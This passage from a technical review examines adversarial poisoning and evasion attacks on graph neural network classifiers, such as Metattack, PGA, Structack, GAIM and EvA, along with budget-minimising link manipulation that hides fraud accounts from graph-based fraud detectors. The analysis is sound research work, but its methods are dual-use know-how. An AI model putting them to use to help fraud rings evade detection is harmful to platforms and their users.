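Metattack solves the problem approximately by differentiating through training. After one step of gradient descent, the weights are θ₁ = θ₀ − α · ∇ℓ_train(θ₀, A′), so they depend on A′. The same holds at every later step up to the last, T. The full derivative is

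dℓ_atk/dA′ = ∂ℓ_atk/∂A′ + (∂ℓ_atk/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA′).

An evasion attack uses the first term, and the second adds the effect on the learned weights. Metattack flips the link with the best score, retrains the surrogate from scratch and repeats until it has used the budget. A 5% budget on Cora therefore takes about 250 rounds of training.

The attacker doesn't know the labels of the test nodes. Meta-Train therefore tries to increase the loss on the labelled nodes, assuming that a model that fails on its own training nodes will also fail elsewhere. Meta-Self instead uses the surrogate's predictions for the unlabelled nodes on the clean graph as pseudo-labels. In the GraD experiments, Meta-Self did more damage to GCNs than Meta-Train on all four test graphs.

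Using pseudo-labels also wastes budget. A GCN misclassifies more than a quarter of the nodes in Citeseer, so roughly a quarter of the pseudo-labels there are probably wrong. If a node's pseudo-label is wrong, changing the prediction to another class can't lower accuracy and may correct the prediction. Changing the loss doesn't prevent this if the new loss still measures success against the pseudo-label.

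*Everything Perturbed All at Once* also proposes an attack, DGA, that adjusts all possible links together and replaces full retraining with one training step. It did about as much damage as the strongest existing attacks while running more than six times faster and using about an eleventh of the GPU memory.

### Three ways to reweight the nodes

Most poisoning methods that try to avoid wasting the budget keep the Metattack procedure and change only each node's weight in the loss.

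GraD is the simplest because it adds no settings to tune. The table shows the accuracy of GCNs that Liu and colleagues trained on the attacked graphs. Meta-Self uses plain cross-entropy.

| Graph | Clean | Meta-Self, 3% | GraD, 3% | Meta-Self, 5% | GraD, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 71.4 |
| Cora-ML | 84.0 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 75.0 |
| Citeseer | 69.9 | 65.0 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
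| Polblogs | 95.4 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 75.8 | 69.5 |

On Cora, GraD did slightly more damage with a budget equal to 3% of the links (about 160 changes) than Meta-Self did with 5% (about 270). The same was true on Polblogs, but not on Cora-ML or Citeseer.

GraD's advantage was less reliable when the victim was a different kind of network. Against a graph attention network, GraD led by 11 points on Polblogs but by only 0.2 on Citeseer. Against GraphSage, Meta-Self did better on Polblogs, reducing accuracy to 64.1%, compared with 66.0% for GraD.

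Wang and colleagues weight nodes by certified size, the number of link changes that provably can't alter a node's prediction. They compute it by randomised smoothing. In this method, each possible link changes its state with a small probability, 0.001 by default, and the classifier labels the node on many such noisy copies of the graph. The more often it gives the correct label, the larger the certified size K. The node's weight in the attack loss is then

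w = 1 / (1 + exp(a · K)).

With the default a = 1, a node's weight is 0.5 when K is 0, about 0.12 when K is 2, and below 0.01 when K is 5.

Under poisoning, the certificate must also cover training, so the attacker trains a new classifier on each noisy copy and counts their votes. Wang and colleagues use 20 copies, compared with 200 for evasion, where the trained model only has to make predictions. Twenty votes rank the nodes only coarsely. When all 20 models predict the same class for a node, the 90% lower bound on the true probability is only 0.1^(1/20), or about 0.89, so all such nodes get the same certified size and the same weight.

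The certificate also applies to the majority vote over noisy graphs, not to the classifier under attack. In a graph the size of Cora, creating a noisy graph by flipping one node pair in a thousand adds about 3,000 random links to the original 5,000. A node's certified size may still help indicate how fragile the node is, but it isn't a lower bound on the node's minimum budget under the ordinary GCN.

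Wang and colleagues added the weights to Meta-Train with a budget of 20% of the links, which lowered accuracy after the attack from 68% to 62% on Cora and from 61% to 52% on Citeseer. (They define these figures as the share of nodes misclassified, but their comparisons only make sense if the figures are the remaining accuracy.) Weights based on degree lowered accuracy by only about two points more than Meta-Train alone on each graph, and random weights made the attack less effective. Wang and colleagues didn't test weights based on the margin, which would have taken far less computation.

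Han, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, do use the margin. Their cost-aware loss multiplies each node's loss by

w = α · exp(−β · margin²),

where the margin is the difference in logits. The attack recomputes the weights as the margins move.

Han and colleagues say that the loss favours nodes with small positive margins over those with negative ones. Because the formula squares the margin, which removes its sign, this preference comes from using separate settings for positive and negative margins. On Cora and Citeseer, α is 4.5 for positive margins and 1 for negative ones, while β is 1 for both. A node with a margin of 1 therefore gets a weight of 1.66, compared with 0.37 for a node with a margin of −1.

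They compared the three versions of the loss within Meta-Self, starting from cross-entropy and from CW. The table gives the accuracy of a retrained GCN.

| Loss | Cora, 5% | Cora, 10% | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 10% | Polblogs, 5% | Polblogs, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.56 | 66.96 | 71.49 | 66.20 | 77.22 | 69.73 |
| with certificate weights | 75.79 | 68.50 | 65.28 | 56.93 | 78.68 | 70.43 |
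| with cost-aware weights | 66.98 | 56.30 | 62.58 | 53.22 | 76.58 | 69.43 |
| CW | 72.75 | 61.85 | 64.37 | 52.17 | 83.71 | 79.45 |
| with certificate weights | 71.40 | 60.84 | 64.76 | 54.98 | 83.09 | 79.87 |
| with cost-aware weights | 69.69 | 58.50 | 60.79 | 53.28 | 83.24 | 76.99 |

With a 5% budget on Cora, the cost-aware weights lowered accuracy by almost ten points more than plain cross-entropy did. The attack on Cora took about as long with cost-aware weights (104 seconds) as with plain cross-entropy (107 seconds), but it took about 84,500 seconds, or more than 23 hours, with certificate weights. The certificate weights also made the cross-entropy attack weaker in three of the six settings, so the extra running time is hard to justify in this test. They may have weakened the attack because they still allow large gradients at misclassified nodes, as Han and colleagues observed on Cora.

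On Citeseer at 10%, plain CW was the best attack. It left 52.17% accuracy and beat the cost-aware versions of both losses by about one point. Han and colleagues tuned their settings for cross-entropy and reused them for CW, which they offer as an explanation for weaker results. Plain CW also beat plain cross-entropy by 14 points, so most of the possible gain came from ignoring nodes that were already misclassified.

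The Polblogs results suggest the opposite. Cost-aware weights improved on cross-entropy by only 0.6 points at 5% and 0.3 at 10%, which is within the margins of error, and CW did much less damage than cross-entropy. The settings that Han and colleagues chose by grid search also give more weight to misclassified nodes, with 0.90 at a margin of −1 and 0.61 at a margin of 1. When these weights are multiplied by the slope of cross-entropy, a node at −1 counts about four times as much as a node at 1.

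So pushing nodes further past the boundary doesn't seem to waste budget on Polblogs. Retraining may undo flips that only just succeed, or changes near badly misclassified nodes may do more to corrupt the learned weights. Han and colleagues don't test either explanation. Still, GraD's six-point gain on the same graph suggests that a better division of the budget exists.

The published results can't show whether GraD or the cost-aware loss is the stronger attack. Liu and colleagues ran their main tests of GraD on the whole of Cora, while Han and colleagues tested the cost-aware loss only on Cora's largest connected component. In tests on the largest connected components of the citation graphs, GraD beat Meta-Self by three to four points at a 5% budget. The cost-aware loss beat Meta-Self by almost ten points on Cora, but each group trained its own victim models, so the two leads aren't directly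 comparable.

### Shifting shares under a fixed total

Han and colleagues call their weights dynamic because the weights change with each node's margin. A node with a small positive margin has a large weight until the attack flips the node. The weight then drops, and the next changes to the graph tend to target other nodes. The total budget, Δ, stays fixed, whereas MiBTack's budget changes during the attack.

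The attacks in this section that change links to lower overall accuracy all take Δ as given, and their results are accuracies at preset budgets. Comparing two budgets still gives a rough idea of how many changes a better loss saves. On Cora, the cost-aware loss lowered accuracy to 66.98% with a budget of 5% of the links (about 250 changes), while plain cross-entropy needed 10% (about 500) to reach 66.96%. Neither attack searched for the smallest number of changes that would reach that accuracy.

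## Choosing which nodes to attack by degree and margin

An attacker who wants to flip many predictions under one shared budget should look for vulnerable nodes, meaning nodes with a small minimum budget. Finding every node's minimum budget is slow, so attackers usually use a heuristic to guess which nodes are vulnerable. The two most common heuristics are to pick nodes with a low degree or nodes with a small margin.

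### Where degree and margin disagree

Suppose a classifier averages a node's own score with those of its neighbours, and gets the node right as long as this average, the margin, is positive. The attacker can only add links, each to a node that scores −1. A node with d links and margin m has a total score of (d + 1) · m, and each added link lowers the total by 1, so the minimum budget is the smallest whole number greater than (d + 1) · m.

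| Node | Links | Margin | (d + 1) · m | Fake links needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 29 | 0.09 | 2.7 | 3 |

Sorting by degree puts A first, although B needs fewer links. Sorting by margin, as in Geisler and colleagues' smallest-margin-first rule, puts C ahead of A, although C needs the most links. Sorting by degree times margin gives the right order here, but only because every fake neighbour has the same effect, which isn't true in a real GCN.

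### How PGA picks its targets

Zhu and colleagues based their partial graph attack (PGA) on these two guesses. They first attacked nodes one at a time with SGA, the single-target attack from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, and plotted a histogram of the resulting budgets. Most nodes needed only a few fake links, so the team argued that a global attack should concentrate on those nodes.

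They ran the projected-gradient attack on a GCN. For the nodes that the GCN had originally classified correctly, they tested how well five statistics predicted whether the attack flipped a node: degree, margin, PageRank, eigenvector centrality (high for nodes whose neighbours are themselves central) and the clustering coefficient (how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other).

Zhu and colleagues scored each statistic in three ways. A decision tree shows how well cut-offs on the statistic separate the two groups. ANOVA compares the difference between the groups' averages with the spread inside each group. Mutual information measures how much knowing the statistic reduces uncertainty about the group, even if the averages are the same. Margin and degree scored highest in most cases. They also trained a standard classifier on each pair of statistics, and degree and margin were the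 best pair in most cases.

This test is partly circular. It labels a node as weak if one attack with a fixed global budget flipped it, which depends on where the attack used that budget. A node with a minimum budget of 1 counts as robust if the attack never targeted it. Gradient attacks tend to target low-degree nodes, and some losses favour nodes with small margins, so the statistics may partly predict which nodes the attack targets. The SGA budgets would have been better labels, because SGA attacked each node separately.

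PGA selects its targets with three filters:

1. It drops nodes that the classifier probably gets wrong already, using a small gap between the two highest logits as the sign.
2. It drops nodes with a high degree.
3. It drops nodes where the same gap between logits is large.

The first and third filters together keep only nodes whose margins fall in a middle range. The first can therefore discard correctly classified nodes very close to the boundary, which may be the easiest to flip.

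Zhu and colleagues set the degree and margin thresholds through a single filter ratio, the share of nodes that each filter keeps. If degree and margin were unrelated, the two filters together would keep about 20% of the nodes at a ratio of 0.45 and about 72% at 0.85. Varying the ratio between these values made little difference on Cora and Citeseer. One likely reason is that PGA's attack loss combines the tanh margin with masked cross-entropy, and so favours small-margin nodes even without a filter.

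### How PGA spends the budget

PGA next picks anchors, the nodes at the other end of the links it may flip. For additions, it starts with nodes that the classifier assigns to a target's second most likely class. It computes the gradient once for all links between targets and these nodes and keeps only the nodes that appear in the highest-scoring links. For deletions, the anchors are nodes within a few links of a target.

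The attack then computes the gradient for the remaining candidate links, flips the K links with the best scores, and repeats until it has used the budget. A larger K saves time, and Zhu and colleagues found that many candidates tied for the best score anyway. But each link is scored before the others in its batch are flipped, so PGA may add two links to a target when one would have been enough.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy after attacks with a budget of 5% of the links. The last four columns are for versions of PGA that choose targets by different rules.

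| Graph | Clean | PRBCD | GR-BCD | Random targets | Margin filter only | Degree filter only | Full PGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Citeseer | 71.5 | 63.6 | 62.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| Cora-ML | 82.9 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 63.9 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Pubmed | 79.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 30.7 | 30.0 |

Choosing targets with the filters instead of at random lowered accuracy by a further 3.7 points on Cora and 14.6 on Pubmed. When Zhu and colleagues attacked the nodes they considered robust, the GCN kept 75.5% accuracy on Cora. These results are better evidence for choosing targets by degree and margin than the statistical test is, because they measure the effect on an attack. Degree seems slightly more useful than margin, which did no better than random selection on Citeseer.

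PGA left the lowest accuracy in 19 of 20 tests on undefended classifiers and in 17 of 20 on defended ones, although many of its leads were under one percentage point. The altered graphs still reduced accuracy when the victim classifiers were retrained on them, to 65.9% on Cora.

PGA's success depends on the surrogate model used to compute gradients as well as on target selection. Zhu and colleagues compared a GCN surrogate with its linearised form. Against a GCN victim on Cora, attacks using the linearised surrogate left the victim with 72.5% accuracy, 6.3 points more than attacks using the GCN surrogate. The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of targets on every graph except Pubmed.

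PGA was faster than the existing attacks in most tests. On Pubmed, the projected-gradient attack took more than 30 minutes, and a version of Metattack without retraining took four hours.

### Are the chosen nodes really vulnerable?

To check its choices, Zhu and colleagues attacked PGA's targets individually and counted how many needed one or two fake links.

| Graph | Targets | One link | Two links |
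|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 276 | 229 | 47 |
| Citeseer | 245 | 199 | 46 |
| Cora-ML | 314 | 269 | 44 |
| Pubmed | 692 | 511 | 107 |

Judged by the budgets found, nearly all the targets are easy to attack, but so are most nodes on these graphs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 250 random Cora nodes, at least 68% needed only one flip, assuming the GCN had classified them all correctly at first. The figure for PGA's Cora targets is 83%. The experiments used different searches and versions of Cora, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the filters are only modestly better than random choice by this measure.

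Adding up the budgets needed for individual nodes can also overestimate how many nodes an attack will flip. On Cora, 5% of the links is 263 changes, enough to flip 246 of the targets if each flip worked separately and had no side effects. The GCN's accuracy fell by 15.8 points, or about 158 nodes if the test set contained 1,000, which is consistent with the reported averages. Some changes probably failed to transfer from the surrogate to the victim, and others may have targeted nodes that had already flipped.

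Zhu and colleagues also propose a hit rate, the share of the budget used for links to nodes that a single fake neighbour can flip. They found that existing attacks had room for improvement on this measure. But a second link to a node that has already been flipped also counts as a hit, so an attack can have a high hit rate and still waste much of its budget.

### Choosing nodes from the links alone

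PGA needs a surrogate, which requires node features and some labels. In *Structack*, Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who knows only the links. They expect a link between two low-degree nodes to strongly affect both, because a GCN gives more weight to links between nodes that have few other links.

They also argue that an attack should link nodes that are far apart in the graph, because nearby nodes often belong to the same community and share a class. Their experiments supported both ideas. They split the nodes into ten groups by degree and added links between each pair of groups. A retrained GCN lost more accuracy when the added links joined two low-degree nodes. Adding links between distant nodes also did more damage than adding links between close ones.

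For a budget of k links, Structack picks the 2k nodes with the lowest centrality and splits them into two halves. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm, which solves the matching problem exactly, to pair each node in one half with a node in the other so that the total similarity of the pairs is as low as possible. Structack links each pair, so every chosen node gets exactly one new link, and it never checks whether a node's predicted class has changed.

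Hussain and colleagues tried 24 combinations of centrality and similarity measures and found no significant difference between the best seven. The table shows the accuracy of a retrained GCN at a 5% budget. The version of Structack in the table uses degree for centrality and measures similarity by how densely the two nodes' communities are linked.

| Graph | Clean | Random links | Structack | Metattack | Projected gradient |
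|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.4 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Citeseer | 71.9 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 63.8 |
| Cora-ML | 85.1 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Polblogs | 94.7 | 83.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 83.3 |

Hussain and colleagues call Structack comparable to attacks that know features and labels. That is fair for Cora-ML and Polblogs, but Structack had no effect on Citeseer, and on Cora, adding random links caused more than half as much damage as Structack did. Structack's clear advantage is speed. It took 1.7 minutes on Pubmed, compared with about 26 hours for the projected-gradient attack, which had to run on a CPU because it didn't fit in the GPU's memory.

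### Choosing which nodes to control

An attacker may control a few accounts and want to use them to change how the model labels others. The attacker must then choose which nodes to alter, and the victims can be any nearby nodes. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, let the attacker change the features of at most r nodes, none with a degree above m. The degree cap excludes highly connected nodes, such as celebrity accounts. The attacker sees neither the model's weights nor its predictions.

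Their importance score uses a random walk that at each step stays put or moves to a neighbour, all with equal probability. If M is the matrix of these probabilities and the GCN has L layers, node i's score is

I_i = Σ_j [M^L]_ji,

where [M^L]_ji is the chance that a walk starting at j is at i after L steps. Under some simplifying assumptions, the expected rise in the attack loss from changing node i is proportional to this score. The attack, called RWCS, picks the highest-scoring nodes under the degree cap.

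Nodes with high RWCS scores tend to have many links, whereas Structack picks nodes with few, because the two attacks have different budgets. Structack's budget limits the number of links, and a single link to a low-degree node has a large effect. Since RWCS is limited by the number of nodes it attacks, it does better with well-connected nodes, which each affect more of the others.

RWCS raised the loss as expected, but once the feature changes were large, the number of misclassified nodes stopped rising with the loss. Ma and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns. Suppose two nodes can each flip the same ten victims, and a third can flip seven others. RWCS would pick the first two and flip ten nodes, although picking one of them and the third would flip 17. Their corrected version, GC-RWCS, picks nodes one at a time. After each pick, it stops counting victims that the pick already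 influences and removes nearby nodes from the candidates.

Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, replace this correction with a formal model. For a set S of altered nodes, victim j flips if

Σ_{i in S} [M^L]_ji > θ_j.

The threshold θ_j is j's logit margin divided by how much the feature change would reduce that margin at full influence. In a one-layer network, each altered neighbour has an influence of 1/(d + 1) on a victim with d links, so the attacker must alter more than (d + 1) · θ_j of the victim's neighbours (counting the victim itself). This number again depends on the product of degree and margin.

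A black-box attacker can't see the thresholds, so this method assumes that they all come from the same distribution. With a uniform distribution, the attack in effect maximises Σ_j min(influence on j, a), where a is the highest possible threshold. Influence on a node beyond a doesn't increase the sum, which keeps the attack from concentrating on the same victims. The sum is also submodular, meaning that adding a node to a set never increases it more than adding that node to a subset of it would, so greedy selection is guaranteed to get within a fixed factor of the best result. But assuming one distribution for all nodes ignores differences in margin, so the attack treats fragile and robust victims alike if they have the same links.

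*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) brings some of that information back with a linearised surrogate. For each candidate, the attack works out which feature changes would change each nearby node's predicted class. The candidate's score is the largest number of nearby nodes it could push into the same wrong class. A node already counted for one candidate can't count for another. The attack then combines the most common of these feature changes into one perturbation for the candidate.

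Yang and colleagues let the attacker choose 1% of the nodes and change 2% of each chosen node's features. They excluded the 10% of nodes with the highest degree. The table shows a GCN's accuracy after the attack.

| Selection method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3 | 74.9 | 85.0 |
| Random | 82.6 | 70.9 | 81.3 |
| Highest degree | 80.0 | 65.8 | 74.3 |
| RWCS | 80.7 | 69.9 | 80.7 |
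| GC-RWCS | 83.1 | 65.8 | 82.1 |
| Influence maximisation (uniform) | 83.5 | 65.1 | 81.8 |
| GAIM | 67.6 | 57.1 | 61.1 |

On Cora and Pubmed, the methods that correct for overlap did slightly worse than random selection, while taking the highest-degree nodes worked better. The order differed for a graph attention network on Cora, where accuracy was 52.7% after influence maximisation and 61.2% after GAIM.

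GAIM's large lead over the other methods in the table comes mostly from its feature changes. The other methods apply the same perturbation to every chosen node, while GAIM tailors the changes to each. When Yang and colleagues made GAIM use a single perturbation too, the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 77.7%, only about two points below its accuracy when high-degree nodes were attacked. The attack is also much larger than the node budget suggests. On Cora, 1% of the nodes is 24 and 2% of the features is 28, so the attacker may change almost 700 feature values.

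### An evolutionary search that looks beyond the easy nodes

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, challenge attacks guided by gradients or by simple rules about degree and margin. EvA is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations and improves it over many generations. Each candidate is a list of links to flip, no longer than the budget. In each generation EvA does the following:

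1. It applies each candidate to the graph, runs the classifier, and measures accuracy on the attacked nodes. Lower accuracy means a fitter candidate.
2. It keeps the best candidates and chooses parents by drawing small random groups and taking the fittest in each.
3. It joins parts of two parents' lists to make a new candidate.
4. It replaces some links at random. Each replacement must have at least one end at an attacked node that the candidate hasn't yet flipped.

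EvA needs no gradients, so it can minimise accuracy directly and can find links that work only in combination. On large graphs, it splits the attacked nodes into groups and attacks one group at a time, giving each a share of the budget.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained classifiers on part of each graph, then attacked a test set of 10% of the nodes. The budget is a percentage of the links that touch the test set, so it is much smaller than the same percentage of all links in the graph. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, which was 81.1% before the attack.

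| Budget | PRBCD | PGA | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 64.6 | 42.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 57.5 | 35.4 |

EvA also led on Pubmed, with 42.9% at a 10% budget against 55.5% for PRBCD. PRBCD barely improved when Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave it more steps or memory, whereas EvA kept improving. EvA's advantage was less consistent on arXiv, where it was slightly weaker than PRBCD at a 1% budget (66.9% against 66.3%) when the nodes were not split into groups.

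PGA was weaker than PRBCD in these tests, whereas Zhu and colleagues found it stronger. The two papers use different training procedures and budget definitions, and PGA's thresholds may not suit the new setting. PGA's advantage therefore seems to depend on the set-up.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also looked at which nodes the changed links touched at a budget of 10%, averaging over ten runs. Both EvA and PRBCD used most of the budget on low-degree nodes, but EvA used more of it than PRBCD did on nodes with higher degrees and larger margins. The researchers conclude that EvA's solutions differ from those of a greedy heuristic that targets only low-degree or small-margin nodes.

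The result is strong evidence that existing gradient attacks, including those with losses designed to favour small margins, used a shared budget far less effectively than they could have. It is also evidence against excluding all high-degree or confident nodes. It is much weaker evidence against treating degree and margin as signs of vulnerability, for two reasons.

An attack that flips more nodes has to flip harder ones. The Cora-ML test set has about 281 nodes, of which the GCN originally classified about 228 correctly. At a 10% budget, EvA flipped roughly 110 of them and PRBCD 63. Even if both attacks had flipped the easiest nodes first, EvA would have used more of its budget on difficult ones.

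When an attack links a fragile node to a confidently classified node of another class, it may do so only to get the fragile node misclassified. Counting the nodes that the links touch includes both, so it doesn't show which nodes were the targets.

EvA's results undermine the idea that vulnerability belongs to each node separately. About 1,500 links touch the Cora-ML test set, so a 2% budget allows about 30 changes. EvA flipped about 34 nodes with these, so some changes must have flipped, or helped to flip, more than one node. A node that needs many changes when attacked alone can need no extra ones if changes made for its neighbours also flip it, and no ranking by individual minimum budget can show this.

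Part of EvA's advantage also comes from its fitness measure, which has little to do with which nodes it searches. In a test on Cora-ML at a 5% budget, a basic version that used cross-entropy as its fitness measure left the classifier's accuracy at 78.9%. Replacing cross-entropy with accuracy lowered this to 54.0%. Adding the rule that directs replacement links to unflipped nodes lowered it only to 53.0%, although the same rule lowered accuracy by six points at a 10% budget.

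Akhondzadeh and colleagues also attacked nodes one at a time, with up to ten changes each. EvA used the tanh margin as its fitness measure because accuracy on a single node is either 0 or 1, so it doesn't show whether a change has brought the node closer to flipping. PRBCD did better with one change, and EvA did better with two or more. On Cora-ML, PRBCD failed to flip 16 nodes within ten changes, while EvA failed on only two. At least 14 nodes therefore looked robust only because PRBCD's search was too weak, and a heuristic fitted to its results would have avoided them.

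EvA needs many runs of the classifier because it tests every candidate in every generation. An attacker who can make only a few queries may still do better by choosing nodes by degree and margin. The most direct test of these heuristics would be to run EvA twice with the same budget, once on all nodes and once only on PGA's targets, and compare the classifier's remaining accuracy.

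## Reaching a required result at the least total cost

Global attacks such as PRBCD and EvA start from a fixed budget and flip as many nodes as they can. Some attackers have the opposite problem. A fraud ring may need all 100 of its accounts to pass as honest and want to pay as little as possible for that. Let T be the set of targets, δ a campaign (all the changes the attacker makes to the graph), c(δ) its total cost, and m_v(δ) the margin of node v afterwards. The ring's problem is

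minimise c(δ) subject to m_v(δ) < 0 for every v in T.

A looser version requires only that the classifier's predictions change for a certain number of nodes, no matter which. As with a single node, raising a heuristic attack's budget until it succeeds gives only an upper bound on the least cost.

### Why separate minimum budgets don't add up

Suppose a classifier adds an account's own score to the own scores of its neighbours, and labels the account fraudulent if the sum is positive. A ring wants to hide three accounts:

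- Accounts a and b each have a score of +2. They share a link, and each also has one honest neighbour with a score of −3.
- Account c has a score of −3, because its profile looks honest, but it has links to two other fraud accounts with scores of +2 each.

All three sums are 1, and each account has a minimum budget of one link change. Linking a to c flips a, linking b to c flips b, and deleting one of c's links flips c. The table compares the combined effect of these three changes with that of a better campaign.

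| Campaign | Changes | Sum for a | Sum for b | Sum for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Link a to c, link b to c, delete one of c's links | 3 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| Delete the link between a and b, delete one of c's links | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first campaign fails because the new links that help a and b also give c two fraudulent neighbours. The second campaign needs only two changes, because deleting the link between a and b removes support from both. Two is the minimum, since changing one link affects only two of the sums.

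The campaign minimum is at least the largest of the separate minimum budgets, because a campaign that flips every target also flips the hardest one. It can also exceed the sum of those budgets. For example, if links to c were the only way to flip a and b, c would still look fraudulent after losing both of its original links, so even four changes would not be enough.

### Hiding a set of fraud accounts

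In *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, Wang and Gong posed this problem for fraud detection. They attacked linearised loopy belief propagation (LinLBP), a classifier that uses links but no node features and isn't a neural network. LinLBP gives each account a starting score q, which is θ for accounts that staff have labelled fraudulent, −θ for those labelled normal, and 0 for the rest. It then repeats the update

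p_u = q_u + w · Σ_v p_v,

where the sum runs over u's neighbours and w is the same small weight for every link. Once the scores settle, accounts with a negative score count as normal.

With Wang and Gong's settings of θ = 0.5 and w = 0.01, an unlabelled account linked to three labelled fraudsters and one labelled normal user scores 0.01 · (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.01 after one update. Three more links to labelled normal users would lower the score to −0.005, and the classifier would classify the account as normal.

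Let B_uv be 1 if the attacker changes the link between u and v, and 0 otherwise, and let C_uv be the price of that change. Wang and Gong's problem is

minimise Σ_{u<v} C_uv · B_uv

subject to two conditions. LinLBP must miss every target, and the attacker may change at most K links at any node.

There is one yes-or-no variable for every pair of nodes, and each of them can affect every score. Wang and Gong therefore simplify the problem. They consider only links with a target at one end or both, and let B_uv take any value from 0 to 1 during the search. They also replace the condition on the targets with a Lagrangian term, a penalty added to the cost:

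total price + λ · Σ_{u in T} p_u.

The attack then alternates between two steps:

1. Run one update of the scores on the graph as currently altered.
2. Hold the scores fixed and improve the targets' link changes by projected gradient descent, which takes four small steps and after each one restores the limits on B. Then round, keeping at most K changes per target. If a link joins two targets, change it only if the results for both targets include it.

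It stops when the share of missed targets no longer changes, or after ten rounds at most.

The penalty only approximates the original condition. With the scores fixed, adding a link between a target and node v changes the objective by C_uv + λ · w · p_v. At the default λ of 1,000, λ · w is 10, so adding a link with C_uv = 1 lowers the objective whenever v's score is below −0.1. This is true even if the classifier already misses the target, so the attack can keep adding links to that target until it reaches the cap K.

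### What the three price schemes changed

Wang and Gong compared three ways of setting the cost of a change. With equal costs, every change costs 1. With uniform costs, each pair of nodes has a random cost between 1 and 10. With categorical costs, linking a fraud account to another fraud account costs 1, linking it to one of 100 normal accounts that the attacker has already compromised costs 10, and linking it to any other normal account costs 100.

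The experiments tested the attack on four graphs. For Facebook, Enron (an email network) and Epinions (a review site), the fraud accounts are a copy of the whole graph, joined to the original by 10,000 random links. The Twitter graph has 21 million users and includes real suspended accounts. The table gives results for 100 randomly chosen targets with K = 20, all of which LinLBP detected before the attack.

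| Graph | Equal: missed | Equal: cost | Uniform: missed | Uniform: links | Uniform: cost | Categorical: missed | Categorical: links | Categorical: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78% | 1,960 | 66% | 1,988 | 2,082 | 60% | 1,891 | 19,342 |
| Enron | 100% | 2,000 | 96% | 1,998 | 2,193 | 89% | 1,884 | 19,257 |
| Epinions | 98% | 2,000 | 94% | 2,000 | 2,078 | 92% | 1,971 | 30,010 |
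| Twitter | 85% | 1,966 | 85% | 1,942 | 2,326 | 82% | 1,855 | 26,550 |

The prices affected which links the attack chose. Under uniform prices, the average possible link costs 5.5, but the links the attack changed on Facebook cost 1.05 on average. Under categorical prices, the changed links on Facebook and Enron cost just over 10 on average, which suggests that most of the new links went to compromised accounts.

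The prices had little effect on how many links the attack changed. With 100 targets and K = 20, the cap allows 2,000 changes, and every run in the table used at least 1,855. Because these totals are close to the cap, they are weak evidence of how few changes would have been enough. On Enron at equal prices, LinLBP missed all 100 targets after 20 changes each, but a smaller K might have achieved the same. Wang and Gong varied K and found that the cost rose in proportion to it.

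Most runs also failed to meet the stated condition. The miss rate reached 100% in only five of the 36 combinations of four graphs, three cost schemes and three ways of choosing targets.

The attack was more effective when the targets were close together in the graph. On Facebook, when every edge change cost the same, the miss rate rose from 78% for random targets to 94% for a connected group, at almost the same total cost (1,980). For connected groups, the total cost grew in proportion to the number of targets. An attack that exploited shared changes, such as the deleted link between a and b, should cost less per target as the group grows. Wang and Gong's attack doesn't seem to have achieved this, perhaps because it tends to use up the cap at each target.

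The changes also fooled classifiers other than LinLBP, though a GCN was the hardest to fool. With a connected group of targets on Facebook, the GCN missed 5% of them before the attack and 54% afterwards, when LinLBP missed 94%. With the same number of changes, Nettack made the GCN miss 64% but LinLBP only 22%. Nettack took nine hours, while Wang and Gong's attack took ten seconds.

### The fewest changes that win 500 customers

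A harmless version of the same problem arises in marketing. Sharma and Singh (2025), in *Dynamic Gradient Influencing for Viral Marketing Using Graph Neural Networks*, look for the fewest changes to a social network that raise the number of customers who adopt a product to a set target. They train a GNN to tell adopters from non-adopters, fix its weights, and count a customer as won when the GNN's prediction changes. The method has the same form as an evasion attack, although it measures predicted adoption rather than actual sales.

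New links must join an adopter to a non-adopter, as when a customer refers a friend. Features can only change from 0 to 1, and only for adopters, as when a customer buys a related product. Every change costs 1. Each new adopter can then refer others, so the order of the changes matters.

Sharma and Singh prove that the problem is NP-hard by building a knapsack problem into a network. In this network, n intermediaries have links to one central customer, who has links to n other customers. Winning intermediary i costs w_i and adds v_i to the central customer's score. The central customer adopts once these additions reach V, and the other n customers then follow. Without the central customer there can be at most n new adopters, so a goal of n + 1 requires winning that customer. Deciding whether this is possible at a cost of W or less is a knapsack problem, with v_i as the items' values and w_i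 as their weights. The proof uses an invented network with adjustable numerical features, so it doesn't show that typical cases are hard.

Their method, Dynamic Gradient Influencing (DGI), wins one chosen customer at a time:

1. For each non-adopter, compute the gradient once and rank all the permitted changes by it.
2. Find how many of the top-ranked changes are needed to flip that node. Start with a number based on the node's degree, double it until the node flips, then narrow it down by bisection.
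3. Subtract the number of new adopters that these changes would produce, counting any other nodes that flip at the same time.
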